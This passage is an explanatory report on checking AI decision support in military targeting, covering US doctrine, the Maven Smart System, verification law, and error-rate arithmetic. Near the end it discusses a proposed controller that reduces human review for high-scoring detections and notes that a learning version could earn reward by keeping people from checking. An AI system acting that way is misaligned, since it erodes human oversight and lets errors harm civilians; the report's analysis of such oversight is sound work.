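# Checking AI decision support in military targeting, and responsibility for the weight of AI outputs in intelligence assessments

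## The targeting cycle, AI decision support and the path of an assessment

Armed forces choose what to attack through a repeated process called the targeting cycle, in which a commander sets aims, staffs develop and choose targets, units strike them, and analysts assess the result. AI is now used in most of that process. Software searches drone and satellite imagery for vehicles and buildings of interest, ranks possible targets and proposes weapons against them. Intelligence staffs have also begun to use language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, on the documents and reports from which they write assessments.

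All of this software makes mistakes, but two organisational measures can help keep them from reaching a decision. First, at each stage of targeting, a reviewer with the authority to reject an AI output examines it before the next stage may use it. Second, a named person or office is responsible for how much weight an AI output gets in an intelligence assessment and for telling the reader how uncertain the output is.

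### The six phases

US doctrine defines a target as an entity or object that performs a function for the adversary and that a commander might act against. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the doctrine for operations involving more than one armed service, divides the targeting cycle into six phases.

1. **Commander's objectives, targeting guidance and intent.** The joint force commander lays down what the operation is for, which kinds of target come first, what counts as identifying one, and who may approve it.
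2. **Target development and prioritisation.** Analysts study the adversary's systems (an air defence network, say, with its radars, airfields and missile sites), pick out individual targets and open an electronic folder on each. Target vetting, a review of whether the intelligence is accurate, belongs here. So does target validation, a review of whether the target meets the commander's guidance, the law and the rules of engagement. The phase produces a draft list in order of priority.
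3. **Capabilities analysis.** Planners match weapons or other means to each target and estimate the effects, including collateral damage, meaning harm to civilians and civilian property.
4. **Commander's decision and force assignment.** Planners pair targets with the forces available. The commander approves, changes or rejects the draft list, and orders go out.
5. **Mission planning and force execution.** Units plan in detail and carry out the attack.
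6. **Combat assessment.** Analysts work out what the attack did, whether it caused collateral damage, and whether to attack again.

Staffs often work on several phases at once. Other countries divide the process differently, but the American scheme remains current. The Joint Targeting School's *Joint Targeting Staff Course Syllabus* (2026), issued in August, bases both of its examinations on these six phases.

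Within phase 5, units work through a shorter sequence: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. Finding means detecting something that might be a target. Fixing means pointing sensors at it until its identity and position are clear enough to act on. Tracking means keeping it in view. In the "target" step, staff validate the target, estimate collateral damage, choose a weapon and obtain approval. A unit then engages the target, and someone makes a first assessment of the damage.

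The time this takes depends on the kind of targeting. Deliberate targeting covers known targets that planners have scheduled for attack or hold ready to attack on call. Dynamic targeting covers targets of opportunity, usually within the current 24 hours. Some of these are known targets that nobody had selected for the period, and others are completely unexpected. Planned targets also go through the short sequence, but its steps mostly confirm decisions that staff made earlier. For an unexpected target, staff must do nearly all the work within the short sequence. The Joint Chiefs of Staff apply the same general intelligence standards to both kinds of targeting, but accept that a dynamic target may be attacked with less detail on file. A single aircraft that carries both sensors and weapons can run almost the whole sequence, with what the doctrine calls "a much abbreviated coordination and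 approval process".

Planning deliberate air strikes takes 72 hours from the commander's guidance to the day of execution, according to *Beyond Targeting*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026). Only a small number of aircraft stay on alert for targets that appear in the meantime. A reviewer may therefore have a day or more to check a planned target, but has only until the target moves to check a dynamic one.

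### Decision support and autonomous weapons

An AI decision-support system is software that uses AI to analyse data or to recommend targets or actions, while a human makes the formal decision. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces computerised decision support to the 1970s, when it ran largely on intricate decision trees. Developers now train models on large volumes of data instead of writing the rules by hand. In a 2025 report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, Blanchard and Bruun divide the software's functions into describing a situation, forecasting what may happen, and recommending what to do. Some systems do only one of these.

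AI decision support systems produce several kinds of output. A detection is a label on a piece of sensor data, such as a box around a vehicle in drone video. A fused track combines reports from several sensors into one object with a position and a path. A ranked target list puts candidates in order. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of a system that marks a person as a potential target because data on his pattern of life correlate with data on other suspects. A collateral damage estimate predicts harm to civilians. Blanchard and Bruun cite commentators who think AI could improve these estimates, which is weaker evidence than a record of improvement. A text summary condenses many reports into a paragraph or a briefing, though Wood and colleagues describe this only as something vendors advertise.

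These outputs go wrong in different ways, which affects how people can check them. An analyst can compare a detection with the image it came from. A ranked list is harder to review because the reader sees the top candidates but can't easily see what the software missed or ranked lower. A fluent summary can omit a source's doubts with no sign that anything is missing. Wood and colleagues argue more generally that a criticism of one type of military AI often does not apply to another, and that critics should say which system they mean.

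Autonomous weapons are a separate category, at least in theory. Once someone has activated such a weapon, it identifies, selects and applies force to targets without further human intervention. Blanchard and Bruun distinguish these weapons from decision support in two ways. First, autonomous weapons operate only while a mission is under way, whereas decision support can enter at almost any point of the targeting cycle, though they think its use in setting the overall aims is still mostly an aspiration. Second, an autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant attacks unless something stops it, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system leads to harm only when a person believes the output and acts on it.

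The same equipment can fall on either side of the line, depending on a setting. The American Patriot air defence system has a manual mode, in which an operator decides whether to engage, and an automatic mode, in which it fires on the selected target by itself.

Dorsey and Bo (2025) raise a deeper objection in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, disputing that such systems merely support human decisions. They examine the reported Israeli use of these systems since October 2023 and argue that the software has become part of identifying, selecting and nominating targets, which can narrow or even exclude meaningful human involvement in decisions that carry legal weight. The systems still meet the formal definition of decision support because a human approves the strike, but the objection makes that definition much less reassuring. A person who chooses among ten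 candidate targets makes a real choice, but one limited by the process that produced the ten. Decision support offers more protection than an autonomous weapon because a human can refuse the output, so the protection depends on that person having the time, information and willingness to refuse.

### The Maven Smart System

The best-known American example is the Maven Smart System. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces, and its main software contractor is the data company Palantir. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a 2026 explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes a map-based screen that combines drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and documents. The version used by US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Computer-vision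 models scan the imagery for objects and mark possible targets with a yellow box. In public demonstrations, a user selects one of these detections, uses time, distance and fuel to compare the aircraft or other units that could strike it, orders the strike, and watches the result on the same screen.

So one piece of software spans most of the cycle, from target development to assessment. After a human approves, it can send the target data and the order to fire directly to artillery units, according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco. Newer tools built on language models let users ask the system questions in ordinary English, work with documents they upload, and request possible courses of action.

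Its role has grown quickly. By early 2026 every US combatant command, the headquarters that run operations by region or function, held licences for it, and in March 2026 the deputy secretary of defense ordered that it become a program of record, with a settled place in the Pentagon's budget. User numbers are less certain. The director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency put active users at 20,000 in 2025, but CSIS extrapolated its figure of roughly 80,000 for 2026 from Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. CSIS also reports that the system helped US forces to strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran, ten times what was possible before the system. The total doesn't show how many of those targets the software proposed and how many a person had put on a list long before.

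The most repeated claim about Maven is that it reduces the staff needed for targeting. In *Building the Tech Coalition*, an earlier CSET study, Probasco (2024) reported that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven and about 20 people, had matched the performance of the targeting cell for urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The 2003 cell had drawn on more than 2,000 people. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco date the Corps's result to 2022, while CSIS places it in exercises of 2023 and 2024.

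The 18th Airborne was taking part in Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises that ranged from simulations to live fire at practice targets, while the 2003 cell was fighting a war. Probasco relied on interviews with people who had built or used the system, and on watching one development exercise in June 2023. The comparison covers headcount and pace, and does not establish that 20 people with Maven make as few mistakes as 2,000 without it.

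Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, has said that analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. Software that gathers the data could free people to think harder about each target. But commanders can also use the saved time to handle more targets, and some want to. Probasco records a hope among army leaders for a thousand decisions an hour, each one choosing or dismissing a target. If a cell of 20 people shared that work evenly, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

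In one episode from the exercises, soldiers noticed that a detection algorithm had become less reliable as the weather changed, and they worked with its developers to improve it. They knew the algorithm well enough to recognize the problem, and its developers were close at hand.

### From collection to consumer

Targeting depends on intelligence, which normally passes through several people before anyone acts on it. The first step is collection, in which a satellite takes a picture, an antenna picks up a radio call or an informant talks. Technicians and software then process this raw material into a usable form, such as a sharpened image or a translated transcript. A single-source analyst interprets one kind of material. An imagery analyst, for instance, reports what a picture shows and how clearly. An all-source analyst combines that report with others to write an all-source assessment,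 a judgement based on several kinds of source. A careful analyst states how likely the judgement is to be true and, separately, how much confidence they have in it, meaning how sound its basis is. The assessment then goes to the intelligence consumer, the commander, planner or official who acts on it.

AI can enter this route at any point. It can label the image before the imagery analyst opens it, find the pattern that the all-source analyst writes up, or draft the paragraph that the consumer reads. It can also shorten the route. Palantir's documentation, as CSIS quotes it, describes Maven's screens as sharing "a live, synchronized view" of the battlespace. Human analysts remain responsible for validating the AI's labels, but where analysts and planners look at the same display, a planner could in principle notice a detection before any analyst has put it in context.

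The path of an assessment meets the targeting cycle at several points. In phase 2, broad threat assessments guide the choice of which enemy systems to study, and intelligence on each target goes into its folder. In phase 5, the find and fix steps rely on fresh sensor data. In phase 6, new collection shows what the strike did. Phase 4 deserves particular attention because the Joint Chiefs of Staff instruct targeting staff to condense the "extensive, detailed target folders" into short briefs, and the commander normally hears a summary of the resulting plan. The doctrine asks for four kinds of information in these condensed files: target development data, the weapons required, the collateral damage estimate, and the odds of the weapon reaching the target. Doubts about the underlying intelligence have no heading of their own, though they could go under target development data.

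### Two ways to lose the truth

Suppose a model labels a long vehicle under a tree as a missile launcher. The imagery analyst agrees, but notes that branches hide half of it. The all-source analyst adds an intercepted radio call from the same district and writes that the site is probably a launch position. A targeting officer opens a folder on a "missile launch site". In the commander's brief, the site is one line in a table.

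Two separate things may have gone wrong here. The vehicle may be a timber lorry rather than a launcher, and nobody may have looked hard enough to find out. If the error passes unexamined to the next stage, every later stage can do its own work competently, choosing the right weapon for a launcher and correctly estimating the blast, and the result is still an attack on a timber lorry. The remedy is an output check, a defined review of the AI output by someone with the power to reject it, before the next stage may use it.

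The other failure is that the caveat about the branches was lost on the way to the consumer. The imagery analyst did the job properly and wrote the doubt down, but the consumer now believes the claim more firmly than anyone who saw the picture. Checking the label again may not fix this, since "possible launcher, half hidden" was a fair description all along. The chain lacked a named owner, meaning an identified person or office responsible for the weight of the AI output (how far it moves the judgement) and for making sure that its uncertainty reaches the person who decides.

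## What is checked at each stage of targeting

Most armies have a legal duty to check the label an AI system gives a vehicle before attacking it. Article 57(2)(a)(i) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires those who plan or decide upon an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that its object is military. They must also do everything feasible to verify that the target is neither a civilian nor a civilian object, that it has no special protection of the kind a hospital has, and that nothing else in the Protocol forbids the attack.

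The United States has not ratified the Protocol, but the rule probably binds it anyway as customary law, which comes from the consistent practice of states. Wolf (2025) takes that view in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* and works out what the duty means when software proposes the targets.

### What "feasible" allows

Lawyers usually read "feasible" as "practicable or practically possible", taking both humanitarian and military considerations into account. For Wolf, a precaution is feasible, and therefore compulsory, when the civilian lives it saves outweigh its military drawbacks, such as slower operations, extra staff, more danger to one's own troops and real targets missed.

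Most of the laws of war do not allow this kind of weighing. For example, a state cannot justify deliberately bombing civilian objects by arguing that sparing them is too expensive. Verification also has a minimum standard. If a system and its reviewers together fail to screen out an extremely high share of civilians, Wolf thinks using the system may amount to an indiscriminate attack, which is unlawful regardless of what a better check would have cost.

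Beyond that minimum, the drawbacks of further checks matter, and they can be large. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, the retired US general David Deptula recalls planners telling him in 2015 that approval for a target in Syria could take more than 45 days. Hardly any mobile target would still be in place after that long. Deptula blamed restrictions that, for some targets, demanded complete certainty of zero collateral damage.

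Wolf gives the example of a slower calculation that halves a system's errors. If two in ten flagged targets are wrong, the slower method spares one wrongly flagged target in every ten. If only one in 100 is wrong, it spares one in 200. The law could require the delay in the first case and not in the second. (Wolf calls the share of flagged targets that are not targets the rate of false positives, but it is the false discovery rate.) So a force must know how often its system is wrong before it can argue that a check isn't worth the time. Wolf lists measuring this as the first precaution in choosing what a classifier looks for.

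### Why the duty reaches every stage

Lawyers' examples of verification mostly concern whether an object qualifies as a target, such as whether a particular bridge is a military objective. Wolf argues from four premises that the duty to verify is much wider and covers every stage at which an error can enter.

1. Verification exists to make it less likely that an attack hits a civilian or a civilian object by mistake.
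2. Such a mistake can start at any stage. Lawyers can approve the wrong class of target, planners can choose an unreliable method or misleading features, software or a reviewer can misapply good features, and a crew can find the wrong building.
3. At every one of these stages, somebody can do something to make the mistake less likely.
4. If the duty covered only some stages, carelessness at the others could lawfully undo the careful work.

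Wolf supports the last premise with the case of a factory. Analysts gather extra evidence and correctly conclude that the factory is a military objective. To protect the pilots, a commander then orders them to attack from a high altitude, where they cannot distinguish the target from similar civilian factories, and they bomb the wrong one. If the duty ended with the analysts' work, it would not govern the commander's choice of altitude.

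Some authority also supports him. Legal writers already discuss NATO's 1999 strike on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade under this rule, and the attackers hit the embassy because they mistook it for a different building. The committee that reviewed NATO's bombing for the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal wrote that a commander must collect and evaluate intelligence on potential targets and direct forces to identify targets properly during operations.

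The argument seems sound for anyone who runs an attack, but weaker for people far removed from one. The treaty addresses those who "plan or decide upon an attack", and a contractor who picked a classifier's features two years before the war is not obviously among them. *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, from SIPRI, which also published Blanchard and Bruun's report, partly closes this gap. It finds that the duty applies during planning as well as the attack itself, and that it "arguably" includes care in design, such as checking whether training data represent the population. It is still unsettled whether the law requires several rounds of verification with deliberate checks for bias, and SIPRI asks states to clarify this.

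### From a legal category to a flagged building

A hypothetical case shows how the stages differ. An armed group assembles attack drones in workshops scattered through a city, and the opposing army uses software to search for the workshops. The software flags a commercial bakery in a low concrete building with a walled yard.

**Legal qualification.** Someone first has to decide which people or objects the army may lawfully attack, either individually or as a class. Here the commander, on legal advice, decides that drone workshops are military objectives. Wolf found few signs that states use AI for this decision or intend to. The main risk is a loose definition, such as "premises linked to drone production", which could cover a shop that sells batteries.

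NATO defines a target more broadly than the United States, whose definition depends on an object's function. NATO's definition covers any area, structure, object, person or group against which a force can use a capability to create an effect, and the United States entered a reservation on this point. Under either definition, only the bakery's use could make it a military objective, so later reviewers need evidence of what goes on inside. SIPRI's experts thought that AI was more likely to go wrong with buildings of this sort than with those such as a purpose-built weapons store, because the judgement depends on how people behave around them.

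**Choice of method.** The army could have analysts search for workshops unaided, or have software propose candidates for analysts to review. Wolf sees no intrinsic reason why the second method must produce more false positives. Whether it does is an empirical question, and a fair test would run both methods in the same city, on buildings whose use is already known from other sources.

**Choice of features.** Wolf distinguishes two kinds of feature by which a system can recognise a target. A legally determinative feature is the fact that makes the target lawful, in this case that people are assembling drones inside the building. A proxy feature only tends to accompany that fact. A uniform is a proxy feature. Soldiers are lawful targets because they belong to the enemy's forces, and the uniform is good evidence that they do.

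Software that has no data from inside a building has to rely on proxies. For a drone workshop, these might be vans that come and go before dawn, heavy electricity use, heat from the roof, and sacks and drums in the yard, but the bakery has all of these too.

Proxies that are weak alone may be much stronger in combination. Wolf imagines ten features. A person who shows all ten has a 90 per cent probability of belonging to the target class. With nine, the probability may be 80 or 75 per cent, depending on which is missing, and with eight it may be 70. A single feature that points the other way could reduce it to 0.1 per cent. Real systems would probably use more features and combine them in more complicated ways.

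Somebody must then decide how close a match has to be. In another of Wolf's examples, a full match has a 99 per cent chance of being a genuine target, but only half of all genuine targets match fully. If the army insists on a full match, it therefore misses half of the workshops. If it accepts a 90 per cent match, it finds more workshops but also flags more bakeries. Whoever chooses the threshold is deciding how much danger to civilians the army will accept in order to find more targets, though it may look like a technical setting on a screen.

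A proxy that works in one region may also fail in another. SIPRI's workshop considered hypothetical loitering munitions (weapons that circle an area while searching for a target) that recognised buildings by shape, layout, architectural style and materials. Participants warned that developers who overlooked regional differences could build errors into the system, and that it might mistake religious gatherings around a building for enemy activity.

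**Classification.** The software now applies the features and proposes the bakery, and a reviewer accepts or rejects the proposal. Wolf describes two checks the reviewer can make. The first is a plausibility test, in which the reviewer looks at the proposal and some of the data behind it and asks whether it looks right. Retracing the software's whole calculation is unrealistic with so many features and so little time. The second is to apply a feature that the software has not used.

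A plausibility test would probably not save the bakery, because vans before dawn and a hot roof would look suspicious to a person too. A street-level photograph of flour sacks, a listing on a public map or a queue of customers at six in the morning might save it. Only new evidence like this provides an independent check, one that does not share the software's likely errors. People also tend to accept what a machine proposes, which is another reason to prefer new evidence to a second look at the old. But the added feature has to be informative, and in the reported Israeli use of a system called Lavender, the only added feature was whether the person was male.

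**Identification and location.** Classification establishes that something is a drone workshop. Identification establishes that the building in view is the one classified earlier, and location establishes where it stands. Even if the software correctly classifies a workshop, an error in a street-number database could send the missile to a bakery two doors away. An army might identify or locate a person by matching a face or tracking a phone, but someone else may be carrying the phone.

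Wolf points out that established procedures don't separate classification from identification, probably because an attacker used to need only one of them. For example, a soldier who meets a man in enemy uniform only has to classify him, while a patrol sent to find a named commander only has to identify him. An attacker needs both when software classifies a target from stored data and someone has to find that target later.

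His other stages fit existing doctrine fairly well. Legal qualification corresponds to target validation and, more broadly, to target development. Rules of engagement may guide the choice of method. The choice of features can be determined by lists of target characteristics, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff treat as the basis for detecting, locating, identifying and classifying a target. Classification and identification take place in the find and fix steps.

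### Vetting, validation and positive identification

A target can pass any one of these checks and fail the others.

Suppose a bakery is proposed as a target because it is reported to be a drone workshop. The officer who vets the target checks whether that description is correct, while the officer who validates it takes the description as given and checks whether the army may attack a drone workshop. Positive identification comes last, when a crew or sensor operator confirms, to whatever standard the commander has set, that the object in view is the one in the target folder.

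The bakery passes validation without anyone making a mistake, because the file describes it as a drone workshop, and a drone workshop is a lawful target. It also passes positive identification, because the crew sees a low concrete building with a walled yard at the right coordinates, just as in the picture. Of the three checks, only vetting, which tests the intelligence, could catch the error. A real workshop could pass vetting but fail validation because the commander has placed the district off limits. In Belgrade, the attackers meant to hit a different building, so identification failed. An armed force can therefore truthfully state that a human validated every target even if no one tested the intelligence.

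In their instruction on target development, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff list the first two checks, vetting and validation, separately and include a sample checklist. An earlier edition of their targeting doctrine specifically added vetting to its section on target development.

Vetting may nevertheless be discretionary. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revised targeting doctrine. It is unclassified but unpublished, so the 2018 edition is the latest the public can read. Bloomberg News reviewed the new text, and its report in the Los Angeles Times, *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike*, quotes the doctrine as calling vetting an "optional process" that the joint force commander may start once the command has assembled a target list. The wording may be older than April, so it doesn't prove that the Pentagon relaxed the rules.

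A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that it would be "unthinkable" to skip vetting for attacks planned for the first day of a campaign. US Central Command vetted targets before the 2026 war in Iran, in which a missile hit a school at Minab. If custom keeps vetting in place, it is likely to be strongest for opening strikes, which planners prepare for months, and weaker for a building that software first flags in the second week.

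The revision focuses more on later checks. One updated section tells commands to issue guidance on limiting harm to civilians and to consider criteria for positive identification. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, also a Bloomberg report, describes a new chapter on the future of targeting. The chapter predicts a move from systems where humans initiate actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It notes "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and a need for ethical guidelines, but does not provide any. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Stricter positive identification would not change the outcome for the bakery, because the crew would be confirming a mistake that someone made much earlier.

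Vetting also depends on whether the reviewer can find the evidence, so analysts have to record doubts where the next reviewer will look. The authoritative American targeting database dates from the 1980s and often relies on manual updates. According to people familiar with the platforms, at least two systems that analysts use to comment on imagery have historically had no connection to the database. If an analyst notes the customers outside the bakery in one system and the vetting officer reads another, the officer won't see the note.

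### Estimating the harm, and judging it

Palantir has demonstrated the Collateral Concern Check Framework, a tool to help estimate collateral damage. It searches the area around a proposed target for schools, hospitals, housing and similar places. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the search always includes the No Strike List, a US register of certain civilian facilities worldwide. The commander chooses which other data to include, how far from the target to search, and how many times to repeat the check during the targeting process. A related Palantir application can use AI to look for civilians in less structured material, such as video and aid group reports, and a user confirms or rejects each finding.

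The extra sources matter because the No Strike List can be out of date, but they have gaps too. Palantir's engineers suggest adding mobile phone location data. SIPRI warns that a system that treats phone activity as a sign of civilian presence will miss people without phones. A model trained without images of people in wheelchairs may fail to detect them. Prewar data also become outdated; for example, SIPRI reports that the share of people with disabilities can rise from about 16 per cent in peacetime to as much as 30 per cent during a conflict. When the estimate shows no civilians, a reviewer needs to know whether the software found none in the data or had no data to analyse.

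An earlier mistake can also make the estimate wrong. A search around the bakery would find the flats behind it. But the file describes the bakery as a drone workshop, so the bakers on the night shift are either missing from the count or counted as enemy workers.

A commander then has to decide whether the expected harm is acceptable. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, argues that no calculation can settle this, because the rule calls for the judgement of a reasonable commander, who has to weigh law, ethics and circumstances together. Military staffs have been turning parts of that judgement into numbers for years, with casualty models, blast radii and risk matrices. Dorsey's main example is the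 non-combatant casualty cut-off value, a preset number of expected civilian deaths above which a strike needs approval from someone more senior. AI produces such figures faster and for many more targets, and she fears that commanders will come to rely on them and could then approve attacks that the figures appear to justify but the law forbids.

One reply is that a commander cannot judge proportionality without some idea of how many people are likely to die, and a careful estimate is better than a guess. SIPRI notes that the law requires a reasonable assessment of the civilian harm an attacker could foresee, not certainty about it. Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, which campaigns to reduce civilian casualties, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that AI could model a given weapon's effects on critical civilian infrastructure more accurately and take account of local building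 materials and terrain.

Dorsey would probably accept much of this. She grants that these tools can sometimes help to protect civilians, but objects to letting them replace the commander's judgement. Software can help to answer the factual question of how many people will be in the flats at four in the morning, but whether their deaths would be excessive is a judgement about what the attack is worth.

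The danger is greatest when a threshold replaces that judgement. Suppose the estimate for the bakery is three civilian deaths, and strikes expected to kill fewer than five civilians need no senior approval. The strike falls below the threshold, even though nobody has asked how much one workshop matters to the enemy's drone supply, or whether attacking at another hour would kill fewer people.

### The last review, and the assessment afterwards

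The situation at a target can change between approval and attack. For example, a family that has lost its home may move into the bakery's yard. The law requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian or that the harm would be disproportionate, so someone with the power to stop the attack must be watching.

People at this stage sometimes know things that aren't in any file. In 2010 Houston Cantwell, then an American F-16 pilot, was escorting an army convoy in Afghanistan when it came under fire from buildings in a town. By his account, the laws of war and his rules of engagement allowed him to bomb the buildings. He could see that the fire was doing little damage, and he and his wingman held back because there were houses nearby. A gunship arrived 15 minutes later and destroyed the firing positions.

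AI can also help assess damage after a strike. Jesse Crifasi, a retired targeting officer writing for the Modern War Institute, suggests using clustering models, which group similar data, and tools that help analysts interpret images of the damage. Before-and-after images would show that the bakery had collapsed. If the assessors only want to know whether the building is down, they will record the strike as a success, which raises the software's apparent accuracy. To discover the error, someone has to ask what the building was. Ovens in the rubble or local reports of dead bakers would be clues.

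The table sets out a minimum for each stage. The entries under "Who can reject" are roles because titles and powers differ between armed forces. No single doctrine lists the records in this form.

| Stage | What the AI produces | Question for the reviewer | Independent evidence | Who can reject | What to record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal qualification | Usually nothing | May we lawfully attack this class of object? | Legal advice; facts about how the class serves the enemy | Commander | Exact definition of the class, with reasons |
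| Choice of method and features | A trained classifier with a threshold | How often is it wrong about such targets in this place? | A trial on buildings whose use is known from other sources | Office or commander adopting the system | Features, threshold, error rates, date and place of trial |
| Classification and vetting | A flagged building with a score | Is the building what the file claims? | New imagery, street-level photographs, human sources | Intelligence reviewers outside the team that proposed it | Sources and their dates; every disagreement |
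| Validation | A place on a ranked list | If the file is right, may we attack? | The law, current guidance, rules of engagement, no-strike lists | Targeting staff or commander, on legal advice | Rules applied and any objection |
| Find and fix: identification and location | A match and coordinates | Is this the same building, and is it here? | A second sensor; separately measured coordinates | Crew or strike controller | Sensor, time, coordinates |
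| Collateral damage estimate | A count or map of civilians | Whom does the estimate miss? | Recent local reports; observation over several days | Estimating staff or commander | Data used, their age, known gaps |
| Proportionality | Only the estimate | Would the harm be excessive? | No measurement settles it; legal advice helps | Commander | Advantage expected, alternatives considered, reasons |
| Last review before release | Live tracks and alerts | Has anything changed? | Live video; reports from people on the scene | Approving officer or crew | Time of last look and what it showed |
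| Damage assessment | A comparison of images | What was the building, and whom did we harm? | Debris, local accounts, hospital records | Assessors outside the unit that struck | Findings against the original file; errors reported to developers |

### Checking everything, or checking by score

Human checks at every stage take time. Suppose a satellite pass yields 1,000 detections, and ten analysts split them up and spend three minutes on each. The last detection waits five hours, by which time a mobile launcher will have moved.

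To avoid the queue, Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff propose in *Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence* that a controller, a small program, decide how much human checking each new detection needs. They have in mind a war between large armies, with thousands of targets a day, many of them vehicles that pose an immediate threat. They argue that human review of every output at every stage of such a war would sometimes be too cautious and too slow. All three work at the US Army War College, and the 18th Airborne Corps, the unit in the Maven exercises, supported their research.

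The controller takes two inputs, each from 0 to 100: the AI's score for its detection and the commander's tolerance for risk, which the commander sets with something like a dial. It classes each input as low, moderate or high, and has a rule for each of the nine combinations. The rules require maximum human involvement when both inputs are low and minimum involvement when both are high.

The method uses fuzzy logic, so the boundaries between low, moderate and high are gradual. In the worked example, the tolerance is 33, which counts as half low and half moderate, and the score is 66, which counts as half moderate and half high. Four rules therefore apply, each with a strength of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Minimum involvement has a value of 0, moderate 0.5 and maximum 1. If two of the four rules call for moderate involvement, one for minimum and one for maximum, the result is 0.25 × (0.5 + 0.5 + 0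 + 1) = 0.5. Any result from 0.25 to 0.75 means moderate involvement.

At the maximum setting, a human verifies the output of every stage. At the moderate setting, a human steps in only if the detection score or the software's assessment of risk to civilians and friendly forces fails to meet a strict threshold. At the minimum setting, software does everything up to the final decision, which a human makes at every setting.

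The case for the design is strongest in open country, against tanks, when friendly troops are about to be overrun, because a delay there gets people killed and few civilians are nearby. A commander in a crowded city can choose a lower setting. Analysts with fewer routine detections to confirm could also spend more time on doubtful ones.

All of this depends on whether the scores can be trusted. Lowrance and colleagues treat them as probabilities. The scores come from a softmax function, which rescales a network's raw outputs to add up to one across the classes it was trained to recognize. If "bakery" is not one of those classes, a bakery may still score very highly as a drone workshop. The designers acknowledge that classifiers make mistakes on inputs unlike their training data, such as when a model trained on exposed targets in summer is shown half-hidden ones in winter. The score may remain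 high even when the classification is wrong. The controller directs people to low-scoring detections, so high-scoring errors get the least scrutiny.

Suppose the bakery scores 95 and the dial is set to 90. The controller chooses minimum involvement, so the first person to consider the building is the officer who makes the final decision. Lowrance and colleagues call that step "validation and authorization". The officer considers the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement, using information and recommendations from the AI. This is validation in the ordinary sense, and the bakery passes it even though no human has vetted the intelligence.

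The design is also hard to reconcile with Wolf's reading of "feasible". To drop a check lawfully, a commander would have to weigh the burden of the check against the number of civilians it would save. That comparison requires measured error rates for similar targets in similar conditions, which a score and a dial do not provide. The dial also combines risk to one's own troops with risk to civilians, although the law treats these differently.

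Nobody had tested the controller when its designers described it, and they list experiments as future work. They also suggest later replacing the fixed rules with a system that learns how much human involvement to require, rewarded or penalized based on whether a human had to correct its past decisions. That could go badly wrong, because fewer people checking means fewer corrections, so the system could earn rewards by keeping people away.

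Two changes would make the design safer. Lowrance and colleagues already want analysts to spot-check raw sensor data for targets that the AI missed. Analysts could also spot-check a random sample of high-scoring detections to learn how often a score of 95 is wrong. The second change draws on two ideas. The controller can take more inputs, such as the likelihood of collateral damage, which the designers mention, and Crifasi argues that doctrine should fix the points at which human intervention is compulsory. An army could combine these by requiring a human to vet any building in a populated area, such as the bakery, before it reaches the target list, whatever its score and the dial's setting.

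## How many errors a check can remove

Even if a person vets every building the software flags, some civilian buildings will stay on the target list. The number depends on how often the software is wrong, how many of its mistakes the reviewer catches, and how rare real targets are.

A hypothetical city has 100,000 buildings, of which 1,000 are military. A detector flags 90 per cent of the military buildings, so it finds 900 and misses 100. It also wrongly flags 1 per cent of the 99,000 civilian buildings, or 990. A reviewer checks all 1,890 flags and rejects half of the false ones.

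| Measure | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | false flags ÷ all non-targets | 990 ÷ 99,000 = 1% |
| False discovery rate | false flags ÷ all flags | 990 ÷ 1,890 = 52% |
| False negative rate | missed targets ÷ all targets | 100 ÷ 1,000 = 10% |
| Detection rate | false flags the reviewer rejects ÷ false flags the reviewer sees | 495 ÷ 990 = 50% |

Wolf uses "detection rate" to describe the reviewer's performance. Engineers often use the term for the share of real targets that a sensor finds, which here would be 90 per cent, so anyone quoting a detection rate should say which they mean.

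### One phrase for two rates

The detector wrongly flags 990 of the 99,000 civilian buildings, a false positive rate of 1 per cent. It correctly flags 900 buildings, so 990 of its 1,890 flags are wrong, a false discovery rate of 52 per cent.

Wolf uses "rate of false positives" both for the false discovery rate and, when he compares methods of classifying targets, for the share of non-targets wrongly flagged. His legal argument doesn't depend on the wording, but a commander who confused the two measures could badly underestimate how many flags are wrong. Suppose a supplier truthfully reports a false positive rate of 1 per cent. A commander who takes this to mean that one flag in 100 is wrong will expect about 19 false flags on the list of 1,890, but there are 990.

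The gap between the two rates depends on how common targets are. If *p* is the share of buildings that are military, *s* the share of military buildings the detector finds, and *f* its false positive rate, then:

false discovery rate = *f*(1 − *p*) ÷ [*f*(1 − *p*) + *sp*]

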